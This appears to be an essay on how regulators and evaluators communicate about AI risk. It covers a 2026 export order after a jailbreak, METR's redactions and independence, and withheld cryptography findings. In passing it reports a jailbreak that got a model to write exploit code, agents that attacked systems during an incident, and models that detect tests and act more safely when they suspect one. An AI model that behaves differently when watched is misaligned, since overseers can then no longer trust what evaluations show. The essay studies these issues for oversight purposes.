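Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the most detailed public explanation. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

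Anthropic was therefore claiming both that the danger had been slight and that it had fixed the problem. Both claims can be true, but they support different conclusions about whether the government had been right to act. Anthropic added that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the public needs to know why they were not good enough on 12 June. This account of CAISI's verdict also came from Anthropic, which benefited from it, but *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, presents it simply as CAISI's finding.

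Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a congresswoman asked him about a claim that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order by raising concerns with the White House. Kessler replied that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. When she asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, but said the law did not require them to.

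CAISI could have thought the safeguards very strong and still judged the remaining risk too high, given what Mythos 5 can do without them. Outsiders could not check whether CAISI did, because the department had published neither the evaluation nor the standard it applied. Spencer Fane noted in mid-July that the exact terms of Anthropic's commitments were also undisclosed.

Without that evidence, people explained the reversal by what they already knew about the government and Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused some military uses of its models, and the two were in court. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) welcomed wider access but called the government's approach volatile. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto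 Licensing System* accepted that the order might have been legitimate, but argued that the secrecy and the feud left little reason to give officials the benefit of the doubt. In September Lutnick described Anthropic as "back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). This encouraged the suspicion that the order had been more about cooperation than risk, though it is also a natural way to describe a company that has started to cooperate.

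### Writing the end of an order into its beginning

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* urged the Commerce Department to publish the nature of the threat and the steps that would end it. A regulator should do this in the order itself, before it knows whether lifting the order will be embarrassing. It needs at least two exit conditions, because the danger may turn out to be fixable or may turn out to be smaller than it seemed. An order like the one against Fable 5 might have included these:

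> We will lift this order if our testers try the reported technique, and related ones the developer has not seen, 300 times each on a corrected version and every attempt fails. We will also lift it if we find that models already available to the public give an attacker the same help. By 19 June, we will publish what we have found. The order expires on 12 July unless we renew it and publish new evidence.

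A technique that still worked 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of failing in all of 300 independent attempts, so 300 straight failures are fair evidence for a claim of "over 99%". Anthropic did not publish how many attempts its own figure was based on. Even if 99% of attempts fail, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic answers that the few responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, but testers would need to check that claim separately.

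Regulators may object that a fixed condition lets a developer pass the test without removing the danger. A developer could indeed train its classifier to recognise one reported technique and leave similar ones open. Testing unseen techniques reduces this problem. The regulator can also add a condition later, provided that it announces the addition and explains what it has learned, so that the developer can tell whether the condition is a safety requirement or a bargaining demand.

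The Atlantic Council's article proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless renewed with new evidence. The Fable 5 order ended in less than 30 days, so this limit would not have shortened it. The article's other proposals would have made more difference. They include published criteria, a right of appeal, and a written finding of broad, continuing harm that reaches congressional committees within 48 hours.

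When the regulator lifts the order, it should publish the test results that met the condition, except details that would help an attacker. It should also say why it is lifting the order, because the reason affects what people who obeyed are owed and what they should do.

| Why the order is ending | What the regulator could write | What it means for those who obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator misread its evidence | "We were wrong. The report we had did not show a serious danger." | Their losses were avoidable, and they deserve an apology and perhaps compensation |
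| New evidence lowered the risk | "One report justified caution. Further tests found less danger than we feared." | Their losses were the price of caution |
| The developer fixed the fault | "The danger was real on 12 June. Our tests show that the new version removes it." | They should use only the corrected version |
| The risk remains but is worth accepting | "The danger is real but rare, and keeping the product off would do more harm." | They can resume, with stated precautions |

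The return of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine belongs in the last row, while the return of Fable 5 could belong in any of the first three, or partly in two of them. Only the Commerce Department can settle which. If the department had found that the jailbreak was minor and Anthropic had also blocked it, it could have written: "We overestimated what this technique could do. The developer has also blocked it, but we would have lifted the order without that change." The last clause is uncomfortable to publish, but it prevents the department from using the fix to excuse its mistake.

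Regulators may also have to restrict a product again after restoring it. In May 2022, a year after restoring Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, American regulators restricted it because of the same clotting disorder. A regulator that reserves the right to reimpose an order, as Lutnick did, should therefore say which findings would lead it to do that, so customers can judge how much to rely on the product.

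The people who had complied with the June order received little guidance. Thubron reported in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion, a legal technology company, had sued and argued that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. According to Spencer Fane, officials imposed and lifted the controls without notice to customers like Legion. Foreign organisations that had been using Mythos 5 could not tell from the 30 June announcement when they would get it back, because Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government. The EU had lost its offer of access days after receiving it, and on 2 July Chatham House wrote only that the EU would "presumably" regain it.

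When customers regained Fable 5 on 1 July, a new classifier stopped harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company that had moved its work elsewhere in June needed to know this before it moved back. A short notice to such customers could have read: "You may use Fable 5 again from 1 July, and so may your foreign staff. Test your software before you rely on it, because the model now refuses some requests that it accepted in June. You do not need to recheck work you did with it before 12 June." The regulator should include the last sentence only if someone has checked that it is true.

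## Keeping trust when evidence is withheld or institutions disagree

The Commerce Department never published the evaluation behind its order against Anthropic's models, so outsiders could not judge whether the order was right. Institutions sometimes have good reasons to withhold evidence, because details of a jailbreak help attackers and a developer's training methods help its competitors. But readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the people who did, so they need to know what those people left out, at whose request, and whether the omissions affect the conclusions.

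### Redaction statements

A redaction is the removal of information from a report before publication, usually because a developer or a government demands it. METR opens its reports on developers with a short redaction statement. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states in one sentence that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. METR's longer statements also explain what the developer had the right to remove.

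METR discloses its funding too. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for assessing developers, but it accepts access and free use of their models. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits during its August investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of that investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

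That assurance did not cover questions outside the investigation. OpenAI limited METR's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own handling of the incident. METR therefore did not check OpenAI's account of how its staff had responded to the warning signs in May and June. OpenAI had also restricted access to the internal model behind most of the attack, so METR could not query it.

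A report can therefore have no important redactions and still omit what readers most want to know. METR described its scope near the start, but an evaluator should state any limits on scope in the redaction statement and name who set them.

The terms differed again in October, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, but they had worked only from its internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight.

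METR had much deeper access for its assessment of 5 November. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

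The redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much less reassuring than August's. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

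| | OpenAI incident, 26 August | Anthropic's risk report, 20 October | Anthropic's rate of progress, 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | More than 1,000 transcripts, over six days on site | Anthropic's internal report | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, over eleven weeks |
| What the developer could do | Redact non-public information | Veto the review or redact any of it | Redact non-public information |
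| Redactions that mattered | None beyond those noted in the text | None | Most of the most informative evidence |
| Payment to METR | None, but about $400,000 in credits | None | None, but free use of models |

METR had seen the least material for the review with no redactions, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how much an evaluator knows.

Readers can check part of the November assessment. Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. This public evidence supports the claim that progress has become faster, perhaps twice as fast. Readers cannot check how much the hidden evidence adds, and METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.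 *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Without a redaction statement, readers would probably be too trusting. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, so silence usually meant a low number. The guessers did not allow for this enough and guessed too high.

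### Whether access on these terms is independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard for accountants.

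Gyges was writing in September, after Anthropic's chief executive had promised METR employee-level access. Six METR staff began working in Anthropic's offices in October, using company equipment. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and share their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But evaluators who need a company's computers and permission to do their work depend on it operationally, at least in a loose sense.

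METR has conceded part of the criticism. In August it disclosed that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had affected its judgement calls about drafting and redactions. It stood by its substantive conclusions and called the investigation an excellent precedent. Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, which METR contradicted on the agents' main goal.

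Doubts about independence should lower trust in some findings more than others. Suppose a reader thinks a developer's models are equally likely to be dangerous or safe. An independent evaluator reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. A compliant one also clears 90% of safe models, but it clears 60% of dangerous ones because it wants to keep its access. If the independent evaluator calls the models safe, the chance that they are is

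0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

If the compliant one does, the chance is only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

But when the compliant evaluator calls the models dangerous, there is an 80% chance that they are (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1)), which is close to the independent evaluator's 90%. A reader who distrusts METR's ties to Anthropic therefore has more reason to discount its reassurances than its warnings. The November estimate is harder to classify as either, because rapid progress alarms regulators but may please investors.

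METR has published findings unwelcome to Anthropic while relying on the company for access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported the report's conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. This is evidence of some independence, though METR might still hold back if it expected a finding to end its access.

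The May review also shows a limit of redaction statements, since readers could easily take "no redactions" to mean that they had seen all the evidence. METR noted that the February report had no specific redactions for it to comment on but relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's August investigation, wants more of the evidence made public. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes in a personal capacity that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. An accountant can vouch for a company's books because other accountants would apply the same rules. Without such rules, an expert's approval is much less useful unless other experts can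 examine the reasons for it.

Others accept the redactions but want somebody outside METR to read the full text. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report, and he urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

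In Britain, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic declined on 4 December for the same commercial reason. The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but not for withholding it from a committee that scrutinises the industry. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety.

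Byrne's distinction is useful because Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions concerns competitors, and a parliamentary committee is not a competitor. A leak could still reach competitors, so the committee would need secure handling, as well as a technical adviser with no ties to Anthropic or METR. It could then report publicly, without revealing the evidence, whether the hidden material supports METR's conclusions and whether each redaction fits the reason Anthropic gave. The second check matters because METR reported that reason without endorsing it.

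### Two discoveries in cryptography

In late November and early December 2026, several institutions issued statements about AI and encryption within a week. The statements concerned two separate discoveries, one published in detail and the other almost entirely withheld.

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so governments are moving their networks to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist such computers. The main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

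On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on results in lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. One describes a new attack that would need a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break either standard. The group expected the attack to improve but advised everyone to continue the move. On 3 December NIST, which sets the American standards, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in those standards.

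The advice on the second discovery became public before the explanation. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), after a briefing from the US, had confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms now in use. The NCSC saw no immediate threat.

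On 5 December the companies disclosed in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that the discovery had come from testing unreleased models. Each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they had told the US government first.

| | Lattice results | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
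| What they concern | Problems related to the new, post-quantum cryptography | Some of the cryptography in use now |
| What the finders disclosed | Four papers with computer-checked proofs | That the weaknesses exist, and that the post-quantum standards are unaffected |
| What they withheld | The model itself | The algorithms affected and the methods |
| Who else assessed them | The Cryptography Incident Review Group and NIST | The NCSC, after an American briefing |
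| Judgement | The American standards remain unbroken | No immediate threat to the public |
| Advice | Continue the move to post-quantum cryptography | Speed it up |

The first discovery concerned the new cryptography that networks are adopting, and the second concerned the old cryptography they are replacing. Anyone who confused the two discoveries would have read that AI had found an attack, that NIST was confident, and that the NSA wanted networks to hurry, and the two agencies would have seemed to disagree. A cautious company might have concluded that the new standards were in danger and postponed a switch that all these institutions wanted it to make.

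The NCSC did state that the two discoveries were separate. NIST's assurance was easier to misread because NIST also issues standards for older cryptography. A headline such as "NIST confident in its standards" could seem to cover those too. Security researchers already give each known software flaw its own reference number, and institutions could do the same for a discovery they can't describe. The NSA could then have written, "This advice does not concern the lattice results that Anthropic published on 30 November."

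Because the companies withheld the names of the algorithms, banks could not tell which of their systems were at risk, and the press began to supply the missing information. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) says that the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, and that Bitcoin's price fell sharply. The companies could have listed more safe algorithms, but only a few are in wide use, so each one they cleared would have helped attackers narrow their search. Clearing the post-quantum standards was worth that risk because people had to know that it was safe to switch to them.

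Both companies also brought forward their switch to post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027. This is a sign that they believed their own warning, because the change costs money and outsiders can check it. The institutions' agreement that there was no immediate threat is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The companies informed the US government, which briefed the NCSC, so their judgements may rest largely on the same analysis.

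According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team. The companies announced restricted access to the findings and new safeguards, but no pause, so readers of the statement could not tell whether the companies had refused, had agreed privately or were still negotiating. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within a few companies.

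An institution that withholds a finding can still let others check later that the text hasn't changed. It writes the finding down, adds a long random number to stop outsiders from testing guesses about the contents, and runs the file through a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It publishes only the fingerprint. When it releases the file, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text is unaltered, though not that it is correct. Anthropic and OpenAI could do this with their methods, and METR with its unredacted report, as long as the models haven't weakened the hash function.

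### How people read disputes among experts

Institutions that have seen the same evidence may still disagree about it, and research gives them some reason to worry about doing so in public. In Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice's 2020 review of experiments on uncertainty in science communication, disagreement among scientists was the kind of uncertainty that most consistently had negative effects on readers, while error ranges usually had neutral or positive effects. But in the COVID-19 experiments by Schneider and colleagues, blaming weak evidence on expert disagreement lowered trust in the estimate about as much as blaming it on a lack of data.

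The effect of disagreement on trust can depend on the subject. Jakob Jensen and Ryan Hurley (2012) gave 242 American students one news article, two that agreed, or two that conflicted. The articles were about dioxin in sewage sludge or the return of wolves to populated areas. Students who felt more uncertain after reading about dioxin rated scientists as more credible, while those who felt more uncertain about the wolves rated them as less credible. A dispute about AI may therefore not have the same effect as one about vaccines.

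Experts also pay attention to the form of a disagreement. Laure Cabantous and colleagues (2011) asked American insurers to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. Some learned that their advisers agreed on a range of probabilities, while others learned that each adviser had given a precise figure but the figures differed. The insurers charged more for flood and hurricane cover when advisers disagreed than when they agreed on a range, but less for fire cover. Michael Smithson (1999) found that people generally preferred vague sources that agreed over precise sources that conflicted, and thought the conflicting sources less credible.

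These results give institutions an incentive to hide a disagreement by reporting a range. If one evaluator estimates that 10 companies were affected and another estimates 40, "between 10 and 40" may sound more competent than "we disagree". But the range is misleading if neither evaluator thinks 25 is likely, because it implies that both are unsure when each is fairly sure and at least one is wrong.

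Quoting both sides can make a lopsided dispute look even. Derek Koehler (2016) told people how many experts held each view on various economic questions. Some people also read a comment from one expert on each side. They were worse at telling questions on which experts largely agreed from those on which experts were divided, even though they had the numbers. If nine evaluators accept an explanation and one rejects it, the report should explain the objection but state the count prominently.

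Readers also look for a reason behind a dispute. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) found that some people attribute expert disagreements to bias or incompetence, and others to the complexity of the subject. If two institutions don't explain why they differ, many readers will assume bias or incompetence.

### Two disagreements with Anthropic

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic both published analyses related to AISI's July incident. They gave different explanations of why newer models behaved better. A reader could mistake this for a much bigger disagreement about whether the newer models behaved better at all.

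If training has made a model more willing to respect limits, the improvement should carry over to ordinary use, but it may disappear outside tests if the model has only become better at recognising them. Researchers could tell which is true by making the tests increasingly realistic and checking whether the good behaviour persists. A newer release date alone can't explain the improvement, since GPT-6 Astra had behaved worse than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's simulations.

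The other disagreement concerned Anthropic's August risk report and the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But METR thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But "METR agrees risk was low" and "METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed warning threshold" would both be accurate headlines, and each alone would leave readers with a very different impression. METR put both judgements in a single sentence at the start of its summary, which makes it harder to quote one without the other.

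The dispute over the threshold seems to be about whether AI speeds up research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that the speedup was less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

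METR had the stronger argument. If the error in an estimate of 1.97 follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is modest for a quantity this hard to measure, the chance that the true value exceeds two is about 46%. Reporting only that the estimate is below two makes nearly even odds look like a no. Anthropic's private position was also closer to METR's than its public one was, so part of the apparent disagreement came from what the company left out. Adding the words "it is plausible that we exceed two" probably wouldn't have helped a competitor much.

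On 5 November, METR published both its estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast and its review of the threshold. The estimate describes October, while the review concerns models from July. Someone who reads them together could wrongly treat the October figure as proof that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July.

METR's staff also disagreed. According to Brinsa, most but not all of the team behind the October estimate supported it. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who had read the report but called it her colleagues' work, as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. This is a stronger claim than METR's "plausible" about July. When staff publish personal views, they and the institution should make clear whose views they are, as Cotra did in her September essay.

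### One agreed message or separate ones

Institutions have the strongest reason to agree on a message when people have to act on it. If AISI advises hospitals to switch an agent off and the developer advises them to keep it on, each hospital may follow whichever advice is cheaper. Advice is also easier to agree on than causes. Two evaluators can differ over why an agent attacked a clinic and still agree that the clinic should disconnect it.

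For explanations and estimates, separate statements are usually better than a joint one. Negotiating a joint text takes time, and the institution that wants to say least can weaken what the others say. If institutions pretend to agree and the dispute leaks, people may also doubt the integrity of all of them. Separate assessments also give readers some protection against error, provided the institutions reached them independently.

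Suppose two evaluators each estimate a quantity with an error variance of σ². If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2.

If two evaluators' errors are independent, averaging their estimates halves the variance. If both used the same logs from the same developer and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only 10%. Evaluators should therefore write down their own conclusions before reading each other's, and disclose which evidence they shared. METR did not see OpenAI's August report before publication, although OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work. The published reports differed about the agents' goals, and readers could examine the disagreement.

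The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee set a single interest rate by majority vote, and the Bank publishes how each member voted and why. A group of AI evaluators could likewise issue one piece of advice along with the votes and the dissenters' reasons.

European food law offers a model for institutions that can't overrule each other. When the European Food Safety Authority and a national body hold conflicting scientific opinions, a 2002 regulation requires them to work together to either resolve the conflict or publish a joint document on the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data. In 2023 the authority cut the daily intake it considered safe for bisphenol A, a chemical used in food packaging, from 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment proposed 200. For anyone still relying on the old limit,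 the thousandfold difference between the new figures mattered less than the fact that both bodies thought the old one was at least 20 times too high.

A joint note on an AI dispute should begin with what the institutions agree on, then give each one's position in words it accepts. It should explain whether they differ over the evidence, its interpretation or a definition, and name a result that would change their minds. METR and Anthropic might have written:

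> We agree that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. We disagree about whether they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic thinks they probably had not, and METR thinks they may have. We have both seen Anthropic's internal estimates, which are too close to the threshold to settle the question. Some of that evidence is confidential, and METR has listed what Anthropic asked it to leave out. We will each make a new estimate before seeing the other's, and publish both on 15 January. If both are clearly above the threshold, Anthropic will treat it as crossed.

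The last sentence would be the hardest to negotiate, because Anthropic would be committing itself before it knew the result. If Anthropic refused, METR could publish the rest of the note and add that the two organizations had not agreed on what would settle the dispute.

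## How well the evidence carries over to AI, and how to test it

Most of the evidence on how to word and revise an assessment comes from experiments about vaccines, unemployment figures, weather and news stories. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people read an AI evaluator's assessment, then its revision, and then said how much they trusted the evaluator. The closest studies measure opinions of AI companies, AI scientists or AI products.

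### Direct evidence on AI

American polls from 2026 show little trust in AI companies or in the government's ability to regulate them. In February, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. In September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*.

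Independent evaluators may start with more public trust. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency (33%) and AI companies (21%), while 17% trusted none of the bodies listed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to direct testing by the government. But respondents were judging independent experts in general, and they might trust METR less after learning that some of its staff work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment.

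Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is the poll that came closest to a live incident. It surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, within a week of the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The survey asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether the model was safe. The government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, while 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Yet 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release, so people can evidently want these models checked without knowing whom to believe about a particular one.

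*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how people see corrections in AI. In February 2025, a panel of 1,716 American adults rated AI scientists and scientists in general on the same 5-point scales. AI scientists scored much lower for trustworthiness (2.97 against 3.56) but only slightly lower on whether mistakes get caught (3.22 against 3.37) and on taking responsibility for them (2.85 against 2.96). An AI evaluator that admits an error may therefore face only slightly more scepticism about self-correction than other scientists do. But the survey did not separate scientists who build AI from those who test it, and the public may see them quite differently.

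Experiments on AI messages are scarcer, and most don't test how to communicate revisions or uncertainty. In March 2024 Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and told some of them that experts expected AI to threaten jobs in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Compared with people who read no date, only the 2060 group worried significantly more about losing work, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The researchers suggest that the distant date may have seemed more credible. If so, people may also doubt warnings of urgent danger. But the researchers did not measure how credible people found the forecasts or test the effect of revising one.

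*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compares a generic disclaimer with four more specific notices about AI risks. Institutions face a similar choice between blanket and specific caveats, but the experiment concerns trust in chatbots for health information. A notice could make people more wary of a chatbot and still improve their opinion of whoever wrote the notice.

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, had people rate descriptions of companies that varied in five respects. Transparency and attention to public feedback raised trust most. They defined transparency as a company understanding its technology and being able to explain it, not as admitting mistakes. There is even less research on outside checks. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, lists a Swiss study of how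 to communicate that an AI system is trustworthy and an American study that interviewed AI auditors, but neither is about what an auditor should say after an incident.

### Differences that could change the results

The CDC was a household name before the pandemic, but few people could say what METR or AISI does, so a single announcement should affect their reputations more. Suppose a reader's rating of an institution is the average of all her impressions of it. If she has 19 impressions of 5 out of 7 and then reads a notice she rates 3, her average falls to 4.9. If she had only one earlier impression of 5, it falls to 4. A good notice would likewise help a little-known institution more.

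But many readers may form no impression of a body they have never heard of. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites one study that found AI certification labels had no effect on trust. In another study it cites, participants may not have known what the label meant. Seals on shopping websites, however, have raised trust. In this respect, experiments with invented speakers, such as the self-critical psychologist, are a better guide to AI evaluators than experiments about the CDC.

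The public may also be the wrong audience to study, because few of its members have to do anything after an AI incident. The people who do include officials deciding whether to issue an order, engineers deciding whether to switch an agent off, and investors. Researchers have asked some of these people for their general views. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, for example, covers surveys in 2022 and 2023. But researchers have not asked them how they react when an evaluator revises its assessment.

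Specialists are probably harder to sway with wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who chose to attend a talk at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI, developed unimpeded, poses an existential risk rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it, and those who already knew the subject moved least. The survey had no comparison group, so this is weak evidence. Specialists are not necessarily more trusting than the public. In a 2025 Pew survey cited in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), 55% of AI experts and 59% of the public doubted that companies would handle AI responsibly. Specialists are also the readers most likely to compare two versions of a page, so a silent edit would probably reduce their trust more than other readers' trust.

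*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends using pictures where possible to show levels of confidence to executives and ministers, who may not be technical, whereas the experiments on ranges and caveats tested sentences. The paper also works through an argument that a model is safe, with seven independent parts that must all hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would have to be about 99.3% confident in each part. If each part is only 95% certain, confidence in the conclusion falls to 0.95⁷, or about 70%. An official who sees "95%" seven times could easily miss this drop, and asking how much he trusts the evaluator would not reveal the mistake.

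The first statement probably matters more for investors than the experiments suggest. An investor who sold shares because of Monday's count of affected companies cannot undo the sale when the count changes on Thursday, however well the evaluator words the revision.

#### When nobody learns the truth

In the vaccine experiments, the confident speaker lost more trust once participants learned the announcement had been wrong. People may never learn that an AI assessment was wrong, because models can often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they are.

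In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), some of them AISI staff, asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The benchmark measures whether models can spot a test when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

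*SayDo* (2026) tests models on hazardous tasks, including controlling robots in simulation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suppose the rate in real use were also 39%. If a model suspected a test in 6% of its episodes, which was the share across models in the robot-control tasks, the measured rate would be 38%, which is close enough. If it suspected a test in half of its episodes, the measured rate would be about 32%. The gap could also arise because the episodes that look most like tests are easier to handle safely.

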